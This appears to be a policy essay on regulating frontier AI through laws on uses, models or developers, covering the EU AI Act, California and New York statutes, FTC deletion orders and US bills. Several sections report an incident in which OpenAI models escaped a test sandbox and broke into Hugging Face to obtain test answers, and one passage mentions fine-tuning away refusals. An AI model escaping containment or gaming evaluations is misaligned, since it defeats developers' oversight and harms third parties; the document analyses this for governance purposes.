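The reason for going beyond the chatbot was a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted without permission, above all the break-in at Hugging Face in July. California made that break-in the centre of its own suit on 16 November. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agent had escaped from a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated. The immediate victim was another AI company, and the harm did not depend on anything a ChatGPT user did, so an age check or a better warning on the chatbot would not have prevented it.

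California nevertheless relies partly on consumer protection, alleging that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety. It also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a legal category for activities that endanger or obstruct the community at large. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Whether or not this works as a defence, it is a fair objection to the remedy, because an order against OpenAI would leave the other labs free to test their models as before.

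Because OpenAI is based in San Francisco, the limits on a state court's power outside its own state would be less of an obstacle for a California court than for a Florida one. A California order requiring OpenAI to test differently could affect the company's hosted models and the ones it trains next, but it would not affect copies of the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

Damages could change OpenAI's behaviour even if no judge ordered anything about a model. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), an October post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, unofficially counted about 80 injury and state lawsuits against the company and suggested that their combined cost made bankruptcy worth considering. That is speculative, and bankruptcy might not remove the models, because weights are valuable property that creditors would want to sell.

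### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

A privacy regulator can act much faster than a court hearing a damages claim. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the mass of personal data used to train the model, told people too little about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. Microsoft's Bing remained available there, although its chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

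The Garante then set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish a clearer privacy notice, ask users' ages, and let people object to the use of their data for training. It also had to correct false information about people on request, or delete it where correction was technically impossible. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. In those four weeks OpenAI had changed forms, notices and settings, but not the trained model. Sun and colleagues see a gap here, because the restrictions applied to the service while the data at issue may already have been embedded in the model. The new right to object could keep a person's data out of later training but removed nothing from GPT-3.5.

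On 30 January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that had become popular worldwide within days. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But DeepSeek had released the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, under a licence that permits almost any use, and people in Italy could still download them from Hugging Face. They could also use R1 through companies such as Microsoft, which had begun hosting it on their own servers.

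The order may still have served the Garante's purpose, which was to protect the data that Italians were sending to DeepSeek, because someone who runs R1 on their own machine sends DeepSeek nothing. The same order would have done little about a concern such as R1 answering dangerous questions, because a downloaded copy has the same weights as the app's model and none of the filters that DeepSeek runs around it.

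### Deleting a model because of its data

When a regulator finds that a company trained a model on unlawfully obtained data, it can try to make the company delete the model as well as the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required this in several settlements. Lawyers call it algorithmic disgorgement, because the company has to give up what it gained by breaking the law.

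In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, maker of the photo-storage app Ever. The company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those photos and any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The company, by then called Paravision, said its latest model used no data from Ever's users, so it could give up the old one and stay in business.

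The FTC applied the same remedy in 2022 to WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app for children had collected data without proper parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In December 2023 the FTC settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. It also had to delete the images and any models built from them, and tell third parties that had received them to do the same.

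In all three cases the company agreed to the deletion, so no court decided whether the FTC could have imposed it without the company's consent. The models were also specialised and presumably cheap compared with a frontier model. The FTC does not appear to have used the remedy against a frontier model, although it has been investigating OpenAI since 2023. A frontier developer would have a strong argument that deletion is disproportionate. If one person's unlawfully collected posts were a tiny part of the training text, deleting the model would waste work worth hundreds of millions of dollars and disable every product that depended on it. The argument is weaker if a large part of the data was collected unlawfully, or if the company knew it was breaking the law. Copyright owners can also ask courts to destroy infringing copies, but they face a similar difficulty.

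European regulators have a comparable power under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how this might apply to AI models. The Irish authority had asked whether a trained model still contains personal data, and what follows if its developer processed such data unlawfully.

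The board said that authorities must assess case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Under its test, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that anyone could extract that data from the model, or obtain it through queries, by means they are reasonably likely to use. A model that fails this test still contains personal data, even though nobody can point to a particular person's entry in the weights.

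The opinion then considers three situations. In the first, a company unlawfully develops a model that retains personal data, then uses it. Whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful depends on the facts. In the second, a different company uses the model, and should first check appropriately whether the developer broke the law. In the third, the developer makes the model genuinely anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then no longer applies to the model itself, and the earlier breach does not make its later use unlawful, although the developer may still face a penalty.

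For serious cases, the board mentions erasing the unlawfully processed part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model, if proportionate. The opinion guides national authorities but does not order any company to delete anything. No authority seems to have relied on it to make a developer erase a frontier model. In the nearest case, which came slightly before the opinion in 2024, the Irish authority took the social network X to court for using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X undertook to stop using the posts it had collected between May and August, but the undertaking did not require it to destroy Grok's model.

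An easier way for companies to deal with complaints about personal data is to stop the product from showing it. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write certain people's names, including "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake. *Ars Technica* reported that the block affected the ChatGPT interface but not the API. Such a filter may satisfy someone who objects to what ChatGPT writes about them, but it doesn't remove anything the model learned about that person, and other products can still use it.

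An order to delete a hosted model would go much further, because it would remove the model from every product that used it. If the model's weights were already public, the order would bind the developer and perhaps companies working closely with it, but not a stranger who had downloaded the weights. European authorities could pursue such strangers separately if they used the model in ways the GDPR covers, but would often have no way of knowing who had a copy. A student model would probably escape deletion too, because an authority might have no grounds to order it if the student had learned from answers that contained little personal data.

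## Laws that act on the frontier model or its developer

A smaller group of laws places duties on whoever trained the model, regardless of which products use it. These laws cover few companies, because few can afford to train a frontier model, and they mostly concern documentation, testing and security. The most extensive is Chapter V of the EU AI Act, which has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. California has had a narrower law since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and members of the US Congress have proposed stricter ones.

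### The EU's duties for every general-purpose model

Under Chapter V, a provider must keep technical documentation about its model. According to the European Commission, this covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing power and energy use, and the AI Office can ask to see it. The provider must also give information to companies that build products on the model. A firm that turns it into a recruitment tool, for example, needs to know the model's limitations to meet its own high-risk duties. The provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of what it trained the model on. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

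The Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on "significant generality", which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a rough numerical test. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token of training text, so a model with a billion weights reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens.

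The test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model meets the definition even if it is below the threshold. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The duties apply to a provider that places a model on the EU market. The Commission interprets this to include offering an API, uploading the weights for download, copying them onto a customer's servers, and building the model into the provider's own chatbot. If the chatbot did not count, a company could avoid the rules by selling only a finished product built on its model.

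Internal use also counts if it is essential to providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that kept its best model private but used it to run customer support would probably be covered. Using the model only for experiments probably would not count, because the definition has an exception for research.

If a developer supplies a model to a firm that builds it into a product for Europeans, the developer is normally the model's provider, wherever it is based. But if the developer clearly excludes the EU from the model's distribution and use, the firm that brings the model into the EU becomes its provider instead.

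### Systemic risk and the 10^25 presumption

Providers have extra duties if their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. They must also protect the model and the computers it runs on, and report serious incidents. The Commission counts the theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident, and also a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems.

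The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that the model will pass it. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the notification may be due before training starts. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. But it cannot avoid the classification by arguing that safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties that come with the classification.

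Training compute is easy to estimate but can be a poor guide to ability. DeepSeek's R1, which people could still download after Italy's order, is based on V3, a mixture-of-experts network that uses about 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per weight per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Yet R1 was close to the best American models of its time on many reasoning tests. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but only once it is aware of the model.

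A student model is especially likely to fall below the threshold because the guidelines count the operations used to generate private training data but not those used to train the teacher. Suppose a developer trains a student with 3 × 10^24 operations, partly on 20 billion tokens of answers from a teacher that uses 200 billion weights per token. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, so the answers add 8 × 10^21 operations, less than 1 per cent. The total would stay far below the 10^25 threshold even if training the teacher had taken 10^26 operations.

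The student model's developer would still have the ordinary duties if it offered the model in the EU, regardless of where the model was trained. It would have the extra duties only if the Commission designated the model or there was evidence that the model matched the most advanced ones.

### The partial exemption for open models

If an open-weight model poses no systemic risk, its provider does not have to keep the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because publishing the weights does not reveal what the model was trained on.

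The exemption covers fewer models than the term "open-weight" usually does. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model without paying, and the developer must publish information on its architecture and use. A licence that allows only research, or that requires extra permission above a certain number of users, would not qualify. Meta's Llama licences would seem to fail because they have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

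OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model probably qualifies. According to its model card, training took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. That would be about 7.6 × 10^24 operations if every chip ran at its full rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second, which training runs do not reach in practice. OpenAI would have to add the computation used for any private data generation that this figure leaves out.

An open model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs gets no exemption, and its provider has to assess and reduce its risks throughout the model's life. This duty is a real constraint before release, when the provider can test the model, remove dangerous material from its training or keep the weights private, but it is much weaker afterwards. Someone who only downloads and runs the weights does not take on the provider's duties.

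### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model in principle becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations, a fine-tuner that used more than 1 × 10^25 would become a provider. Its documentation would need to cover only the modification. But because the original was above the systemic-risk threshold, the fine-tuner would also have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

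A fine-tuner that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In this example, a company that used 5 × 10^24 operations would be a provider only if it could not find out or estimate the original figure. This gives the original developer's customers a reason to ask for it.

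Few modifications come near these amounts, as the Commission acknowledged in 2025. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals would take about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the threshold in the example, and could make the model much more dangerous. The Commission could say that this significantly changes the systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative. But the Commission says in its FAQ that companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third, so a company that had removed the refusals could reasonably object to being treated as a provider.

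A developer's changes to its own model do not create a new model, however much computing they take, because the Commission treats everything the developer does after the main pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share their weights, are therefore one model with one continuing set of duties. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, whether the customer or the developer counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights.

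### What the Commission can enforce, and what it has done

The duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards and have a model recalled from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

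So far the AI Office appears to have used only the mildest of these powers, which is to request information. It made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries and had not joined informal talks with the office. Another concerned safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

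Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the signatories, and that Meta did not sign. Meta has the same legal duties, but must explain how it meets them by other means and can expect more questions.

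A recall would work well against a hosted model, because the provider could stop serving it in Europe within hours, but not against downloaded copies of open weights. A recall could also apply to a foreign student model on the EU market, although it would be hard to collect a fine from a developer with no staff or money in Europe.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

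A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and protects unreleased weights. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain behaviour, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must publish a report on it that includes a summary of its risk assessments.

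SB 53 also covers models that nobody outside the company can use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

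Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation for large developers, a small amount for a company with billions in revenue. The law also gives no official the power to approve or stop a model. This may help explain why California's November suit against OpenAI relies partly on older, more general laws.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The two laws have the same compute and revenue thresholds and impose similar duties, including for internal use. Developers will have to report incidents faster than under SB 53, within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial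 Services will oversee large developers.

Both laws clearly bind the developer of a hosted model above the threshold. They also apply to a company that releases the weights of such a model, but neither lets the state withdraw the weights afterwards. A student model trained abroad will usually fall outside both laws because its training took fewer than 10^26 operations. If it took more, the wording of the laws could cover the developer, but a state would struggle to penalise a company that does no business there.

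The version of the act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered some student models. It counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing to make it cost more than $5 million. The amendments moved the act towards California's definition, which has no such rule.

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of this kind. In December 2025, the president told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding some funding (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order cannot repeal state statutes, though a court or Congress could override them.

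### Voluntary review in Washington

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *AI Legislative Status*, by the law firm Buchanan, describes the order as creating a voluntary vetting regime for advanced models, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it seeks early government access to models. By late July the White House had shared draft standards with the leading developers but had not published them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

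In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a separate accord with Trump, also voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December, signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Developers may find voluntary review harder to refuse than its name suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. The government can also put pressure on developers in other ways, and it briefly placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. But a review that depends on cooperation covers only the models that companies submit. Reviewers could examine an American developer's weights before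 release, but they would have no power over weights already in circulation or a student model whose foreign developer doesn't take part.

### Three bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier models, none of which had become law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ most in what triggers government scrutiny.

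| Bill | Main trigger | Who evaluates | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training, then the developer's size (July version) | Independent organisations | Introduced in July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Independent organisations | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Use inside or outside the company; growth in ability | Government evaluators | Discussion draft of 2 December |

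The July version of the FRONTIER Act used the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, any developer above that threshold would have had to publish information and report incidents, and those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have needed a safety framework and a yearly independent audit. The Commerce Secretary could have suspended or restricted development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

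That version would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill and the other two bills leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues consider Trahan's bill the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

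Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

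SAFE is also the only one of the three that directly addresses growth in capabilities. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the inputs used to develop them. The Center could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs, such as computing power, would be easier to check than limits on capabilities, which would need agreed tests that a developer could not easily game.

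OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows why it matters when a law's duties begin. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues, the agent escaped during an evaluation and used two models, one of them an internal prototype. A requirement for approval before release would have applied too late. SAFE would require testing earlier, before internal use, but a developer could argue that evaluating a model doesn't count as using it. Duties that begin with training would already have applied if the prototype or an earlier OpenAI model had passed the threshold. But they could have prevented the break-in only if an auditor had noticed that the test environment was insecure.

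None of this is likely to become law quickly. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Even if SAFE passed, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

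All three bills could bind an American developer that hosts its own model. For open weights, MONITOR and SAFE would apply when they are most useful, before anyone outside the company has a copy. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a way to shut down their advanced systems, but there is no way to shut down copies that others have downloaded.

Student models trained abroad would be the hardest to reach. A compute threshold would miss many of them, and a foreign developer could publish a model's weights online without seeking US government approval.

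## Whether to regulate uses, models or companies

AI laws differ in what triggers their duties, which may be the use of a tool to rank job applicants, the amount of computing used to develop a model, or a developer's revenue. These choices reflect a disagreement about whether lawmakers should mainly regulate uses of AI, the models, or the companies that develop them. Hardly anyone in the debate wants to regulate only one of the three, but the emphasis affects who bears the cost and which harms the law leaves uncovered.

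### The argument for regulating uses

Supporters of use-based regulation argue that the law should deal with harmful uses of a model, such as defrauding a pensioner or unfairly rejecting a job applicant, and leave the model itself alone. They reason that a model's weights cause no harm until somebody uses them, and that millions of other people may be using the same model to write ordinary letters.

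The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known version of the argument for this in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The email can be ordinary because the malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model writing the email has no access to. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Biological weapons raise the same difficulty. Most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a developer could guarantee that a model never helped only by making it refuse all bioengineering requests.

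The deployer usually knows more than the model's developer about the setting in which the model is used. A bank knows what its chatbot can do to a customer's account, and a hospital knows whether a doctor will check an answer before a patient acts on it. Rules for banks or hospitals can take these details into account in a way that a rule for a general-purpose model cannot.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, to be where attackers use a model's output, but they would not regulate only uses. They would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. And they accept that some output is a problem whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted material. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe,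 argues more generally that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

The phishing example is also dated. An agent today might write the email, build the fake login page and send the message, so the malicious part would be in its context. A careful attacker could still split the work across separate conversations.

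In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore favour a range of defences and consider the most neglected to be resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harmful uses of AI and recover from them. A modest example is an email scanner, which works whether a message came from a chatbot, a stolen copy of a model or a student model. An order against one developer cannot cover all of these sources. But such defences are expensive, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that much of the cost falls on the rest of society rather than on the developers who profit from AI.

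Use-based rules can also be more burdensome than they look. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments and risk plans for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other opportunities. A firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment of the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. The bill partly exempted small businesses, but it covered far more companies than will ever train a frontier model, and most of those companies would have known little about how the AI worked.

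### The break-in at Hugging Face

A more serious objection to use-based regulation is that a model can do damage before anyone builds a product on it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol, its most advanced public model, and a more capable unreleased model could attack computer systems. Its researchers turned off filters that normally block dangerous requests and put the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

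Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

A rule about customers' uses would not have applied, because there were no customers. A defender of use-based regulation could reply that testing is a use and that OpenAI was the user. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) blames OpenAI for disabling its own safeguards and misconfiguring the test environment. The same weights would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI in a properly isolated environment, which is consistent with the view that safety depends on context. But here the developer was the party that knew the context. A use-based law broad enough to cover the test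 would have to regulate what developers do internally, and would look a lot like regulation of companies.

Downloaded weights cause a different problem, because the only deployer may be the person misusing them. Duties on intermediaries would help. Developers often cannot track how widely people use their open models, so *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests doing this through the sites that offer the models for download and the services that run them. Such services could also watch for misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose. These measures would not affect somebody who already has a copy and a computer that can run it.

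### The argument for regulating models

If a model can find exploitable flaws in software, every product built on it may have that ability, and so may anyone with a copy of the model. Supporters of model-based regulation want someone to look for such abilities before the model spreads. Only the developer, or an evaluator it lets in, can do this during training. Only the developer can then retrain the model or decide not to release it, while a shop whose chatbot runs on another company's API cannot. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose making models the main target of regulation, agree that some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, would probably arise in training and that users could do little to detect them.

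*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a rule based on training compute also places a light burden on the industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, each only once or twice a year.

That depends on the threshold continuing to cover only frontier models. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, the figure that California and New York use. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that figure by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then the rule would cover many models well behind the frontier.

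A compute threshold can also miss frontier models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models also do better with more time to reason, so an operator can improve the results without changing the weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing regimes based on training compute attach no duties to the compute a model uses when it answers.

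Developers may exploit these gaps. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways to build a powerful model while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, enlarge an existing model, reuse one through distillation or similar methods, or use more computing for each answer. Lawmakers can close some of these loopholes by counting more kinds of computing, but they then have to decide, for example, whether a failed training run counts and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. If two American states decided differently, the same model could count as a frontier model in one but not the other.

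The best defence of compute thresholds is that they only pick out models for further scrutiny. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) treats compute as this kind of filter. On this view, a threshold can cover some harmless models without doing much damage, provided that the first duty it imposes is only to test or report.

Maldonado would prefer a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would keep up to date. This would match the danger more closely, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it could discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would subject them to the law. A compute threshold avoids this problem because no company can carry out a huge training run without knowing roughly how much computing it is paying for.

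Tools and instructions are harder to handle, because they can give a model new abilities after the developer has finished testing it. An evaluator can test the model with tools that users are likely to have, but not with tools that don't exist yet. The usual answer is to require the developer to keep testing after release, which works better for hosted models than for downloaded weights.

### The argument for regulating companies

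Dean Ball, who later joined the White House's science office, and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose making the developer the main target of regulation. In their illustrative wording, the law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, which works because a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight by mismanaging its other business, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI developer might, for example, fail to protect a secret training method from a foreign government, or fail to vet an employee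 who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also have a highly capable agent that knows little about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows a great deal. Testing each model alone could fail to reveal what the two can do together.

Their proposal also removes much of the need to decide where one model ends and another begins. A covered company could have to report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in anything it was training, storing or deploying. This duty would apply whether a router and three networks counted as one model or four, and whether or not an update produced a new model. Somebody would still have to decide which spending counts as advanced AI research, but a company that spends $10 billion would be covered regardless of how a few hundred million of it was classified.

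A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. This seems right, at least for American companies.

Company-based rules have more trouble with developers that are too small to be covered. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model behind R1, at less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A small company that builds on existing open weights could spend even less, and someone who only holds a copy spends nothing on development. Foreign companies may exceed the threshold and still ignore the law. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, thinks regulating the use of AI within a country is broadly feasible,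 but verifying what developers are doing at the global frontier is much harder. That difficulty applies to model-based rules too.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. Strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international cooperation. They argue that society would still need rules for the leading companies, because new risks are likely to appear there first, and should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Their position on infrastructure is close to that of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who hold a different view of what to regulate.

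### A medical chatbot that gives bad advice

Suppose a small company sells a medical chatbot built on another developer's hosted model, and the chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a common drug. Use-based regulation suits this case well because the company knows that patients will rely on the answers, and a regulator could require it to check doses against a reliable database or have a pharmacist approve them. Model rules aimed at mass casualties would probably not apply to the error, and a company rule with a $1 billion threshold would exclude the small company, though perhaps not the model's developer.

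Even so, the deployer may not understand why the model makes mistakes. The American health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the tool did well in Epic's own validation but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the sepsis it detected was sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Researchers found the failure using hospital data, but it was caused by how Epic had trained the tool. A hospital therefore needs information from the developer as well as knowledge of its own patients. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that studying models makes sense where people rely too much on flawed medical advice.

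### A model that never leaves its developer

A duty to test models before release would never have applied to OpenAI's prototype. Even a duty that applied earlier might not have covered the environment in which OpenAI tested the prototype, if it concerned only the model.

Current law seems to have left much of this to the company. Kwon and Casper (2026) found that frontier AI rules vary widely in whether they cover models used internally. Arnold and Llerena doubt that state laws required OpenAI to report the break-in. Most kinds of incident that must be reported under those laws involve injury, death or enormous damage. The remaining kind involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's voluntary framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents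 caused by unreleased models.

Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Fortune* that governments should oversee what AI companies do internally, as they do with banks and with laboratories that handle dangerous germs. She suggested running the usual pre-release tests on a company's best internal models every quarter. This would show outsiders more of what the models can do, but the break-in happened during a test, so more tests could also mean more chances of an escape. Klonick addresses that risk more directly by proposing independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, security standards for the tests, mandatory incident reports and liability for harm to third parties. These are mostly duties on companies, and they would make sense even if the next prototype were no more capable than the last.

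### An anonymous fine-tune of open weights

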